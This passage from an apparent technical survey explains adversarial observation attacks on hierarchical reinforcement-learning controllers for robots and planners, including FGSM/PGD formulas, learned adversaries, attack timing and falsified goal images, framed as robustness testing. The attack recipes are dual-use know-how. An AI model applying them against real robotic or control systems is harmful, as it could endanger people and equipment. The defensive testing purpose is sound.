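On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the ordinary critic attack did less damage than random noise. The negative figures for Ant and HalfCheetah mean that the learned adversary made the robots run the wrong way, while Robust Sarsa only brought them roughly to a stop.

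For Robust Sarsa and the learned adversary, the table shows the lowest reward found in a search over attack settings, and the full evaluation used hundreds of separate adversaries. Anyone comparing the two levels of a hierarchy should put equal effort into tuning the attack on each, or the level with the better-tuned attack will look weaker.

### Why attacking one step at a time can miss the worst case

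Maximal action difference and critic-based attacks both choose each perturbation as if it were the last. This holds for critic-based attacks even when the critic's estimates are perfect, because Q gives the return assuming the policy reads true observations from the next step onwards. The worst-case equation for a fixed policy instead uses the value under continued attack.

Suppose one false reading, A, makes a robot stumble and lose 5 points. Another, B, makes it lose only 1 point but leaves it at the top of a staircase, where a second false reading would make it lose 50. A critic-guided attacker chooses A twice, for a total loss of 10 points, while an attacker that plans over both steps starts with B and causes a loss of 51.

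An attacker that plans ahead can also exploit the timing of high-level decisions. An error just after a decision has nearly k steps to grow before a new subgoal can correct it, and that time shrinks to almost nothing by the end of the interval. If the rules cap the number of false readings, the attacker should therefore place them early in the interval, which an attacker with a one-step objective has no reason to do.

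The one-step attacks are still worth running first because they take little compute. A learned adversary is most useful when they fail. If maximal action difference already breaks the controller, there is little need to train an adversary to show that the controller is vulnerable.

### A path planner, a learned controller and a shield

Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan (2022), in *HiSaRL*, attacked the lower level of a genuine two-level system, although only part of its upper level is learned. In their example, a sweeping robot has to reach its charger without hitting walls or cats. In the upper level, a planner searches a map with A* or RRT*, two standard path-finding algorithms, and outputs a series of subgoals, which a small learned policy can move when the map is out of date. The low-level controller learned through reinforcement learning to reach whatever subgoal it receives. Its reward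 at each step was how much closer it had moved to the subgoal.

A safe plan does not help if the controller strays from it, so Xiong and colleagues added a shield based on a Lyapunov function. This tool from control theory assigns a number V(x) to the robot's state x, measured relative to a subgoal. V is zero at the subgoal and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step as the robot approaches the subgoal. The states where V is below some constant C form a region around the subgoal. If V keeps falling, a robot inside the region cannot leave it.

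The planner rejects subgoals whose regions contain an obstacle, and the regions of neighbouring subgoals overlap. While the robot is inside the region of the last subgoal or the next one, it heads for the next subgoal. If it leaves the last subgoal's region without entering the next, the shield sends it back to the last subgoal. The shield changes the subgoal and never overrides an action. A high-level controller might also change the subgoal, but the shield can do so at every step.

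A neural network learned this V from a million recorded steps, so V is not guaranteed to keep falling. On 200,000 further steps, five trained versions broke the required conditions at most 0.3% of the time.

To steer the robot off its plan, the attacker needs to know how a change in observation will affect the robot's next position. The simulator does not supply that derivative, so Xiong and colleagues trained a second network, $f_{dyn}$, to predict the next state from the current state, the action and the recent history h. They then applied a single FGSM step:

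$$\hat s = s + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial f_{obj}(f_{dyn}(s, a \mid h))}{\partial s}\right)$$

where $f_{obj}$ is the distance from the planned path. Anyone who reuses this should differentiate only through the action and hold the state inside $f_{dyn}$ at its true value, because the false reading does not move the robot. The formula leaves this unclear, and a literal reading would repeat the mistake that Zhang and colleagues corrected in the critic attack.

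A second version of the attack also falsified the input to V to make the robot appear safely inside its region. The printed formula for this version has the wrong sign. It adds the sign of the gradient, which raises V, but hiding a deviation requires lowering V.

The test course was a line of cats that the robot would hit if it strayed more than 30 cm from the plan. Each setting had 100 runs, with attacks at random times. The attacks affected 20% to 100% of steps and added up to 4 cm of noise. When the attack falsified only the controller's input, the largest deviation stayed below 15 cm in every setting. When it also falsified the Lyapunov function's input, deviations grew considerably and first exceeded the 30 cm limit with 4 cm of noise on 60% of steps.

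The result is encouraging for layered control, but with large reservations. An error of 4 cm grew into a deviation of more than 30 cm only after the attacker also blinded the component responsible for repairs. But Xiong and colleagues reported no runs with the shield switched off, so the 15 cm figure does not show how much is due to the shield and how much to a steady controller. The attack was also weak, a single gradient step aimed at the robot's next position. A learned adversary might have breached the limit with less noise.

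The breach required unusual access because the attack computed one false input for the controller and a different one for the Lyapunov function. An attacker who spoofs a position sensor that both use cannot do this and would need access to the software. Xiong and colleagues left attacks on the planner for future work.

In tests that added noise to the robot's actions instead of its observations, more noise sometimes produced a smaller deviation. Strong disturbances triggered the shield more often, and it kept pulling the robot back. Damage to a system with a repair mechanism may therefore not rise steadily with the attack budget. A tester should try several budgets, including small ones that might not trigger the repair.

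### Policies that take a goal as an input

A subgoal-conditioned controller closely resembles the single-level policies used in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which receive a state and a goal and learn to reach the goal. In *Representation-Based Robustness in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wu and colleagues argue that critic-guided attacks are poorly suited to these policies. The reward is 1 when the agent is close enough to its goal and 0 otherwise, so most steps give no information about which actions are better, and the Q estimates are poor.

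Their attack does not use a critic. The first layer of the policy network converts the state and goal into a representation, a list of 256 numbers. The attacker builds an opposite input by reversing the sign of the state, the goal or both, and computes its representation. PGD then adjusts the observed state, within a budget of 0.1, to bring its representation as close as possible to the opposite one. As a result, the policy acts as though it were in a very different situation.

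Yin and colleagues tested policies for a simulated robot arm. On a reaching task, a policy trained with DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions, had a return of 29.92 without an attack. A PGD attack from earlier work lowered the return to 20.14, and the new attack lowered it to 1.86. On a task in which the arm picks up an object, the earlier attack raised the return from 14.82 to 19.92, while the new one lowered it to 7.83.

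The attack did not always work. The return barely fell for a policy that had learned the reaching task by imitating its own past successes, from 22.04 without the attack to 20.97 at worst. On a sliding task, the attack eliminated all the reward, but this means little because the policies had scored at most 2.55 there without it.

According to the paper's text, noise was added only to the state, and the columns of the results table differ only in how the attacker built the opposite input. The table's caption, however, describes some columns as perturbing the goal. The difference matters because noise on the state corresponds to an attack on $o_L$, while noise on the goal would correspond to tampering with the subgoal.

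The value of a critic-based attack as a robustness test depends on how the low-level controller was rewarded in training. HIRO's internal reward is based on the distance to the subgoal and changes at every step, so a critic has plenty to learn from. If the controller was rewarded only for reaching its subgoal, the critic had less to learn from. A failed attack is then poor evidence of robustness, and the tester should add an attack that needs only the policy.

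### A walking robot that passed its standard tests

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Both are single-level policies, but they do the job of a low-level controller by moving the joints to follow velocity commands from a person or a navigation program.

In the first experiment, a simple controller walked a simulated robot forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. Four standard tests using random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same limits on its pushes made the robot fall every time. This is strong evidence that random testing misses weaknesses that a trained attacker can find. The adversary controlled only forces on the robot's body, so the experiment did not test the effect of false observations.

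People did little better than the random tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds five minutes each to topple the same robot with pushes and false commands. Three succeeded, after 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. A comparable learned adversary took 1.38 seconds.

The second controller was much more robust, and a team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. This time the adversary could falsify the robot's estimated orientation by up to 3 degrees, alter the velocity command by up to 0.5 m/s or 0.5 rad/s, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet. Any two of these attacks together made the robot fall, but no single one was enough.

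These results suggest that testing only attacks on the low-level observations would have made this controller appear robust, even though false observations combined with false commands could topple the robot. In a hierarchy, the high-level controller issues the commands, so the combined attack involves both levels. The observation-only attack was also tested only within the chosen limits, and a better adversary might still succeed.

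The limits were realistic, since the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. Shi and colleagues then tried false orientation and false commands together on the physical robot. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and the test stopped just before the robot hit the ground. With errors of at most 2 degrees, it stayed up, as it had in simulation.

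The adversary's reward determined whether the attack worked. When Shi and colleagues reversed the sign of the robot's reward, the adversary failed to make the robot fall. A walking robot's reward includes many terms for tracking the commanded speed and saving effort, and the adversary learned to lower those instead. Their successful version penalized the adversary for every step that the robot stayed upright and gave it smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its joints. A tester who wants to find falls, collisions or missed subgoals should reward the adversary for causing them.

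Without further restrictions, the adversary also tended to jump between the largest positive and negative errors, which real sensors rarely do. Shi and colleagues limited each value's change to a tenth of its maximum per step and penalized adversary networks whose outputs changed abruptly. On stairs, the adversary learned to turn the robot and bring it to the edge before making it fall, a plan that a one-step attack would miss.

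### Attacks that select their targets and use the past

Some recent attacks try to use the same budget more efficiently. STAR, the 2025 method of Zhang and colleagues who studied the four-wheeled robot, keeps the gradient's direction but learns how much of the budget each feature gets. At each step, a network labels every feature as critical or redundant. If the full budget is ε, critical features can move by βε and redundant ones by (1 − β)ε, which is 0.8ε and 0.2ε when β is 0.8.

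STAR lowered the average reward of single-level policies for two simulated four-legged robots, by 33.9% on Aliengo and 45.4% on ANYmal. Each policy takes 34 numbers as input. Random noise with the same budget lowered the reward by about 1.5%, and the best ordinary gradient attack lowered it by 28.4% on Aliengo and 38.2% on ANYmal. STAR's improvement over the gradient attacks is modest, and on Aliengo it is smaller than the variation between episodes. All the comparison attacks were random or gradient-based, so the experiment does not show whether STAR beats a fully learned adversary.

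STAR concentrated its perturbations on body orientation and the front legs, with timing that seems to follow the robot's steps. For someone diagnosing a controller, this pattern may be more useful than the extra damage the attack causes, because it shows which readings to protect or duplicate first.

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, focus on timing. Their attacker is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it reads the recent states, actions and its own earlier perturbations over several spans of time. It learns from recorded attacks. For each recorded perturbation, it estimates an advantage A, which measures how much more effective the perturbation was than usual in that situation, and then compresses it:

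$$\tilde A = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

Compression hardly changes small advantages, but it keeps every value from exceeding 1/λ, so one large overestimate cannot dominate training. During an attack, the network predicts the highest available advantage and generates a perturbation to match it, both in a single pass.

In the Atari game Breakout, a single-level PPO policy scored 426.58 without an attack, 40.56 under white-box FGSM and 6.88 under the new method. Against another policy, an existing learned attack reduced the score slightly more than the new method did, to 6.42 compared with 6.56. Overall, He and colleagues report an improvement of about 3% over earlier attacks that learn from reward.

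That is a small gain for a much more complicated attacker, and theory suggests why. If the victim has no memory and the attacker knows the full state, the best perturbation depends only on the current state, so history doesn't help. History might help more against a hierarchical policy than it did in Breakout, because an attacker who cannot read the policy's current subgoal and step count could try to infer them from recent behaviour, but nobody in this line of work has tested this.

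### Execution margins and repair from above

The first thing to measure with a low-level attack is the controller's execution margin, the largest perturbation under which it still carries out its subgoals acceptably. The tester chooses a failure criterion, such as straying 30 cm from the path or missing the subgoal by half a metre, and raises ε until the first failure. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the margin was above 4 cm when the shield worked properly. For the physical ANYmal, it was between 2 and 3 degrees of orientation error when the attacker also controlled the commands.

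The margin has to cover how far the robot can drift before the high-level controller issues a new subgoal. If an attack pushes the robot off course by 2 cm per step, it can drift 20 cm when the controller decides every 10 steps and 40 cm when it decides every 20. Xiong and colleagues' shield checked the robot at every step, so their result probably overstates how well designs that wait longer between decisions would perform.

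Measuring how much the high-level controller's replanning offsets the attack takes one extra run. The tester records the subgoals from a clean episode as absolute positions, so that they stay fixed if the robot drifts. The tester then attacks the low-level controller twice from the same starting state, once with the recorded subgoals and once with the high-level controller choosing freely. If the return is 100 without an attack, 40 with the recorded subgoals and 75 with free choice, replanning recovered 35 of the 60 points lost with the recorded subgoals. If the adversary is learned, it is best to train a separate one for each condition, because one trained against recorded subgoals has had no chance to learn to defeat replanning.

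The repair can also be negative. The attack may push the robot into places that the high-level controller rarely encountered in training, where it chooses poor subgoals even though its observations are correct. The return with free choice will then be lower than with the recorded subgoals, and hardening the low-level controller alone would not fully solve the problem.

How much replanning helps depends heavily on the type of failure. A new subgoal can redirect a sweeping robot that has wandered off its path, but a walking robot that has fallen over may be unable to follow any subgoal. For tasks that depend on balance, the execution margin therefore matters more than the quality of the replanning, and the tester should count falls separately from missed subgoals.

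## Attacking the high-level controller

The reverse test keeps the low-level controller's observations true and falsifies only what the high-level controller reads when it makes a decision.

### Falsifying only the decisions

If the high-level controller decides every k steps, the test program perturbs its input at steps 0, k, 2k and so on:

$$g = \pi_H(o_H + \delta), \qquad a = \pi_L(o_L,\, g), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\, r_i$$

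Between decisions every component reads true values, including an option's termination function and HIRO's subgoal update.

The tester also has to decide whether the attack may alter the description of the task, such as the final goal. In *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the high-level controller receives the current state and the final goal, while the low-level controller receives the state and a subgoal. A false final goal misleads every decision in the same direction, whereas a false state may ruin one decision and not affect the next.

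Some designs make it easy to attack this level alone. In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), the controller receives only global information about the game, and each sub-policy has its own state space. Isolating the high level is harder in Director, a hierarchy that learns from camera images, because both levels use the output of one world model (described in *On the Benefits of Pixel-Based Hierarchical Policies for Task Generalization*, Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024). The world model is a network that compresses past images and predicts what comes next. The tester has to run it on both the true and the falsified image, pass the falsified result to the high-level controller, and then discard that result so that it does not stay in the model's memory.

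The objectives from the low-level attack also apply to the high-level controller, and the critic-based one is easier to use here. Luo and colleagues train the high-level critic on the environment's reward, summed over each interval, so it already estimates what the attacker wants to reduce. The attacker searches for the false observation ŝ that minimizes $Q_H(s, \pi_H(\hat s))$. A learned adversary acts only once per high-level decision, so a 500-step episode with k = 10 gives it only 50 perturbations to learn from, and it will probably need more episodes than an adversary that acts at every step.

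### How far a false reading can move a subgoal

A controller has Lipschitz constant L if a change in its input never changes its output by more than L times as much. For continuous subgoals this gives

$$\|\pi_H(o_H + \delta) - \pi_H(o_H)\| \le L\,\|\delta\| \le L\varepsilon$$

where L refers to the norm in which the tester states the budget. With L = 3 and a budget of 0.1 units of position, the subgoal moves by at most 0.3 units.

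A single constant for the whole controller hides large local differences. Suppose the controller gives the robot in the ⊃-shaped corridor subgoals 4 units ahead along the first side, then switches to subgoals 4 units ahead along the second over half a unit of travel. The subgoal changes by about 5.7 units while the position changes by 0.5, an average slope of about 11. A false shift of 0.1 units in position can therefore move the subgoal by about 1.1 units near the corner, but may hardly move it on the straight.

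For a neural network, multiplying the largest stretch factors of the layers gives an upper bound, but it is often far too large to be useful. PGD gives a lower bound because it finds only some of the harmful perturbations. Both figures are worth reporting, since the true maximum lies between them.

The bound applies to a single decision. A 500-step episode with k = 10 has fifty decisions, so if the high-level controller never corrected the robot's course, displacements of 0.3 units in the same direction would add up to 15 units, nearly a full side of the corridor. If the controller corrects half of the robot's deviation at each decision and the attacker adds 0.3 units each time, the deviation levels off at 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 units.

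### When a false reading changes the option

A controller that picks from a fixed set of options works like an image classifier. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) makes this comparison for policies with discrete actions, noting that an attack succeeds when it changes the decision and that any method for fooling a classifier can be used.

Suppose the controller scores every option, picks the highest, and each score has Lipschitz constant L. An attack can lower the top score by at most Lε and raise the runner-up by at most Lε. The choice can therefore flip only if

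$$\text{top score} - \text{second score} \le 2L\varepsilon$$

With L = 3 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.6. If the two best scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the attack might change them to 1.7 and 1.8, making the robot run the wrong option. If they are 2.0 and 1.2, the runner-up reaches 1.5 at most and the choice does not change. A gap below 0.6 does not guarantee that an attack will succeed, because there may be no single perturbation that shifts both scores by the full 0.3.

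This gives the tester a quick first measurement. If a clean run has 50 decisions and only 12 have gaps of 0.6 or less, an attacker with this budget can cause the first flip at no more than those 12. After a flip, the robot visits different states, where the tester has to measure the gaps again. The rule also assumes that the controller always picks the option with the highest score. If it samples options according to their probabilities instead, no gap is large enough to guarantee protection, because even a tiny perturbation may shift the odds slightly.

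A flip may not do much harm. If the scores accurately estimate the return and later observations are true, the option chosen under attack is at most 2Lε worse than the best one, or 0.6 points of return in the example, because the attack can't close a larger gap between their scores. A single false decision can greatly reduce the return only if the scores change steeply, are wrong, or measure something other than return. The last is common because the scores in a policy trained with PPO measure how strongly the policy prefers an option, not the expected return.

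### What happens until the next decision

A false reading at a decision step sets the target for the next k actions, even if every later reading is correct. With k = 10, the robot may walk away from its route for 10 steps and need about 10 more to return, so one false reading can delay it by about 20 steps.

If an attack makes the high-level controller choose the wrong subgoal, a competent low-level controller will not correct the mistake, because in most designs its observation does not show that the subgoal is wrong.

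Some staged systems follow their plans less closely. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* tested a robot model whose executor receives the camera images and the instruction as well as the planner's waypoints. Erasing the target position from a waypoint changed the actions only 0.6% as much as redrawing the executor's random noise did, and did not lower the success rate. The researchers then fed the target directly into every layer of the executor and trained the executor to use it. Success on a set of long tasks rose from 91.0% to 96.2%, and erasing the target now lowered success by 7.4 percentage points. The change probably also made the robot easier to mislead through its planner.

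An attack on the high level can fail because the low level does not follow the subgoals it receives, so the tester should test the effect of changing the subgoal directly before trying false observations.

How long a high-level mistake lasts depends on how often the controller makes a new decision. The cyber-defence controller in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) picks a specialist sub-agent at every time step, so a wrong choice lasts one step unless the attacker attacks again. *Physical AI* describes a robot model that reuses its high-level reasoning for five steps. In the simulated version of the waypoint robot, the planner makes a new plan only after the robot has carried out the whole previous one. At the median of 7 steps per waypoint on the long tasks, a plan of seven waypoints lasts about two and a half seconds. The physical version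 replans after the first waypoint.

One possible remedy is to shorten the interval, which has little effect on performance in some designs. Luo and colleagues trained their policy on a maze task with intervals of 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps and got success rates of about 0.9 with all four. For Cristea-Platon and colleagues, though, 8 steps worked best on walking tasks. A shorter interval helps against an attacker who can send only a few false readings. But it also creates more decisions to falsify, and it may achieve nothing against an attacker who controls the sensor throughout.

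When an option has its own termination condition, the duration of a mistake can depend on where the option starts. Suppose "follow the corridor" ends at the next junction. If the controller wrongly picks it just before a junction, the robot loses two or three steps, but if it does so at the start of a long corridor, the robot walks to the far end. The average duration over all options doesn't show this difference, so the tester should log how long the wrongly chosen ones ran.

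The high-level controller's next decision repairs the damage from a false observation only if the controller then reads true values and the damage is reversible. Memory can also hinder recovery. The high-level policy of *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026), a layered robot model, generates a new subtask from a fresh observation at every inference step, but also keeps a memory of the execution so far. If the results of a false observation enter that memory, a true image one step later might not fully undo them.

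### Subgoals that the low-level controller never practised

The false subgoals discussed so far have been ones the robot could reach. An attack can also push the subgoal outside the range the low-level controller was trained on, and the controller may then fail to follow it at all.

This can happen without an attacker. Luo and colleagues ran HIRO on a simulated humanoid in a maze and found that poor guidance from the high level made the robot lose its balance and fall, even though the low level received true observations.

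Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured more directly how much harm bad subgoals do. They worked with LeWorldModel, a world model that compresses each camera image into an embedding (a list of numbers) and predicts how the embedding will change when the agent acts. A planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome matches an image of the goal. Their extension, Hi-LeWM, keeps this planner as the lower level and adds an upper planner that searches for subgoals.

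In the Push-T task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. With goals 50 steps away, the original single-level planner succeeded in 52.7% of episodes, while the hierarchical version, Hi-LeWM, succeeded in only 38.7%. Hi-LeWM's success rate rose to 73.3% when it received real intermediate states from recorded episodes as subgoals. Its upper planner had found subgoals that the model rated highly but that lay outside the training data. Restricting its search to subgoals near recorded behaviour raised success from 38.7% to 48.7%.

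The lower planner was the same throughout, so bad subgoals alone nearly halved its success. An attacker who chooses the worst subgoals could presumably do at least as much damage. However, both levels here are search procedures, and a learned low-level policy might react differently.

Caselli and colleagues also compared replanning with fixing the full list of subgoals at the start. At 50 steps, the fixed list raised success further, to 64.0%, but at 75 steps it reached 22.0%, compared with 32.7% for replanning. Under attack, one false observation at the start can spoil every subgoal on a fixed list.

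A tester can distinguish a wrong subgoal from an unreachable one with a measure that Luo and colleagues use in training. It divides the robot's distance from the subgoal at the end of the interval by its distance at the start. A robot that starts 10 units away and finishes 3 units away scores 0.3. If an attack lowers the return while this ratio stays low, the low-level controller is competently pursuing the wrong target. A ratio near or above 1 means that the controller could not follow the subgoal. Limiting subgoals to the range seen in training may help with unreachable subgoals, but not with wrong ones inside that range.

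### Choosing which decisions to attack

Lin and colleagues, whose timed attack on Atari policies needed only a quarter of the frames, chose their moments in 2017 with a simple measure of preference:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The attacker attacks when c(s) reaches a threshold β and tries to make the policy take its least preferred action. A higher β means fewer attacks. The idea is that when the policy strongly prefers an action, the choice probably matters.

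The measure also applies to a hierarchy, with options in place of actions, and the attacker needs to compute it only at steps where the high-level controller chooses an option. In a 500-step episode with 50 such decisions, this reduces the number of ways to choose which steps to attack from $2^{500}$ to $2^{50}$.

But the measure conflicts with the flip condition because it favours decisions with a wide spread of scores, which are often the hardest to change. This did not stop the Atari attacks, because policies that take thousands of pixels as input are very sensitive. A high-level controller that takes only a handful of numbers may not be, in which case an attacker who follows the rule will waste false readings on decisions that cannot be flipped.

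A tester with a simulator can do better by directly measuring how much return each mistake loses. The tester saves the state at every decision, forces the runner-up option, lets the episode continue with true observations, and records the drop in return. The tester then uses PGD to find which of these flips the budget allows. Suppose flipping each of three decisions would lose 1, 30 and 50 points, and their score gaps are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. At a threshold of 0.6, the third is out of reach, so the attacker should try the second, which loses more return than the first despite its larger gap.

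Later attackers learn when to attack. In *Less is More* (2024), which attacks driving policies without access to their parameters, the adversary outputs a switch value and a target action for the car at each step. If the switch value is negative, the adversary leaves the observation unchanged. Against a hierarchy, the same adversary could act once per high-level decision and output a target option instead of a target action.

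An outside attacker first has to find the decision steps. With a fixed interval of 10 steps, the attacker has only ten possible starting points to try, and regular changes of direction may reveal the right one. Options of variable length are harder to time an attack against, because the attacker has to predict when each one will end.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment in driving, drones, games or cyber defence appears to have falsified the observations of a learned high-level controller without also attacking the level below.

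None of the closest studies attacks the observations of a high-level controller. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) perturbs a drone policy's observations with a multi-step gradient attack, but the policy has a single level. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) attacks teams of agents in StarCraft battles and simulated football, not a controller that sets their subgoals. HiSaRL's planner was not attacked, and work that trains skills on worst-case subtask sequences lets an adversary choose the subtask directly instead of perturbing a controller's observations.

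The closest work to a test on a true hierarchy comes from cyber defence. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) splits the defence of a simulated network into subtasks, each with its own sub-policy, and coordinates the sub-policies with either expert rules or a learned master policy. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to devise intrusion strategies against two versions of this defender and used a second model to turn the strategies into programs. The average return of one version fell from −133 against the simulator's standard intruder to −850 against the new one, and that of the other fell from −941 to −2,242.

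That is strong evidence that these defenders are brittle against an adaptive opponent, but it doesn't show which level failed. The intruder changed events on the network rather than the defenders' observations of them, and Masukawa and colleagues reported only the whole system's return. The master policy may have chosen the wrong subtasks, or the sub-policies may have carried out the right ones badly.

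### A false goal image in LeWorldModel

The closest experiment on falsified observations attacks a planner that has no learned hierarchy. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng et al., 2026) alters the goal image given to the original, single-level LeWorldModel. The planner compares its predictions with this image throughout the episode, so the image serves a similar purpose to a subgoal.

The attacker needs the parameters of the encoder, the network that turns images into embeddings. For Push-T, the attack has four steps:

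1. Render the goal scene with the block moved by about 17 pixels, twice the distance that still counts as success.
2. Compute the embedding of this false scene.
3. Use PGD to find a small change to the true goal image that brings its embedding as close as possible to the false one.
4. Give the altered image to the planner before the episode starts, and leave the live camera images alone.

The main limit on the perturbation was 4/255 per pixel, too small for a person to notice. Unlike the perturbations of 0.001 in the early Atari attacks, these changes are preserved when the image is stored in 8-bit format. Computing each perturbation took about half a second on a graphics processor.

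On Push-T, success over 300 episodes fell from 87.0% to 32.3%. The table gives success rates in per cent for all four tasks. The "false scene" column shows the result when the planner received the rendered false goal itself. The noise budget was 8/255.

| Task | No attack | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | False scene | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 87.7 |
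| Two-Room | 86.0 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 38.4 | 87.2 |
| Reacher | 61.2 | 29.6 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 60.4 |
| Cube | 70.0 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.6 | 70.8 |

At a budget of 8/255, the attack left the block in Push-T closer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of episodes, while random noise did no harm. This is the pattern to expect when a capable controller pursues a wrong target, rather than when the planner simply breaks down.

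The attack reduced success least on Cube, in which a robot has to move a cube to a target position. It did mislead the encoder, since at 8/255 the altered image had closed 97% of the squared distance to the false embedding, but in 73.2% of the episodes the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start. In the remaining episodes, the planner succeeded only 38.8% of the time without an attack, so there were few successes to prevent, and the attack lowered the rate to 28.4%. A tester who attacks a high-level controller should likewise check how many episodes depend on its decisions.

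Errors in drawing a false scene can spoil the measurement of an attack. In Reacher, a task that involves moving a simulated arm, the researchers' renderer drew the floor pattern slightly out of place. Redrawing the goal image with the arm in the correct position was enough to cut success from 56.0% to 27.3%. They therefore took their false goals for this task from real recorded images. Anyone who builds false observations with a renderer should first run the policy on a redrawn but otherwise unchanged scene.

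Bhosikar and colleagues also left the goal unchanged and falsified the live camera images whenever the planner replanned, which reduced success on Push-T to 35.3% at 4/255. LeWorldModel's built-in check compares each predicted embedding with the next camera image, but it does not cover the goal image because the model never predicts it.

In learned hierarchies too, a small change to one image should be able to replace the target without disturbing the component that pursues it, and the harm should depend on how much the task relies on the falsified quantity. The success rates do not carry over, because LeWorldModel runs a new search for actions at each replanning step and its false goal stayed in place for the whole episode. A high-level policy uses a trained network to map observations to subgoals. It may be more or less sensitive to such changes, and it can recover at its next decision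 if its observations are accurate again.

Hi-LeWM is a convenient system for narrowing the gap. Its upper planner reads the goal image and produces a subgoal, which its lower planner works towards. The same altered image would therefore attack only the high level. Caselli and colleagues have already measured how the system behaves with good and bad subgoals.

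## Attacking both levels at once

An attacker who falsifies a sensor that both controllers read can't separate the levels as a tester can, so both receive the same error:

$$g = \pi_H(o + \delta), \qquad a = \pi_L(o + \delta,\, g)$$

An attacker who is inside the software, or who controls two sensors that feed different levels, can choose a separate perturbation for each level, $\delta_H$ and $\delta_L$. If both perturbations have the same limit ε, this attacker can reproduce any shared-sensor attack by making them equal, and can attack a single level by setting the other perturbation to zero. The best separate attack is therefore at least as damaging as the best shared-sensor or single-level attack. A shared-sensor attack sometimes does less harm than an attack on one level.

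Part of the separate attacker's advantage may come from a larger perturbation budget, since it applies two perturbations of size ε instead of one. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a similar problem in teams of agents by applying either small perturbations to all of them or a larger one to a single agent. Someone testing a hierarchy can likewise run the double attack twice, once with the full ε for each level and once with ε divided between them.

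### How much the two levels share

Some hierarchies are designed so that both levels use the same representation of the observation. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in which one network encodes each video frame for both the manager and the worker, so a perturbation that corrupts the encoding reaches both levels. The manager computes a goal at every step, and the worker acts on the sum of roughly the last ten goals. One perturbed frame therefore affects the worker directly for one step and through the goals for about ten, although the other goals in the sum dilute the error.

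A high-level controller meant to follow the slow-moving parts of a task may also depend on fast-moving ones. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in a learned hierarchy, fast-moving parts of the state explained 35% of the variance in the high-level policy's output in a large maze and 73% in a task with two cubes. The researchers traced this to their options, which keep information about the action needed next. When they rewarded the low level using a success test that considers only slow-moving quantities, the options kept less of this information and the policy performed as well as before. The researchers did not attack the policy, but a false reading of a fast-moving quantity could plausibly disturb both the choice of option and the agent's movements.

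### Two paths from one reading to the action

For a small error in a shared observation, the chain rule gives the action's total sensitivity at a decision step:

$$\frac{da}{do} = \frac{\partial \pi_L}{\partial o} + \frac{\partial \pi_L}{\partial g}\,\frac{\partial \pi_H}{\partial o}$$

The two terms still represent the direct path and the indirect path through the subgoal, but the same error now drives both. Between high-level decisions, the policy keeps the subgoal in memory, so a new error can affect the action only through the direct path.

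The two terms reinforce each other when they have the same sign and partly cancel when they have opposite signs. Both can happen within one observation. For example, a policy might read two sensors and output a single number, with direct sensitivities of −0.5 and 0.3 and indirect sensitivities of 0.25 and 0.2. The total sensitivity is then −0.25 for the first sensor, where the terms partly cancel, and 0.5 for the second, where they reinforce each other.

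With a budget of 0.1 per sensor, a shared attack can move the action by 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.075. An attack on the low level alone can move it by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.08. Separate perturbations for the two levels can move it by 0.125, because the attacker can choose the signs so that their effects don't cancel.

Tests on robot models that reason before acting give some evidence about the relative size of the two paths, although these models are staged systems and not learned hierarchies. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a plan in words and then acts. The plan and the action both depend on the same encoded camera image. When the researchers perturbed the image with FGSM, the size of the change in the plan had a correlation of 0.44 with the size of the change in the action.

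The direct path probably caused most of the drop in success. Ten steps of PGD on the image, at a budget of 8/255, cut the success rate from 93.0% to 49.8%. Swapping the object named in the plan for a random one lowered it by only about 8 percentage points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because PGD searched for a harmful image while the swap was random. A well-chosen false plan might do more harm.

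### A robot that drifts off centre

A corridor example shows how these paths behave over time. Let y be the robot's distance from the centre line in centimetres, positive on one side and negative on the other. Every 10 steps, the high-level controller sets a target offset g equal to half the observed y. At every step, the low-level controller moves the robot by half the difference between g and the observed y. With true readings, a robot that starts 16 cm from the centre is about 8 cm away after 10 steps and 4 cm away after 20.

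Now add a constant error $e_H$ to the high-level reading and $e_L$ to the low-level one:

$$g = 0.5\,(y + e_H), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.5\,(g - y_t - e_L)$$

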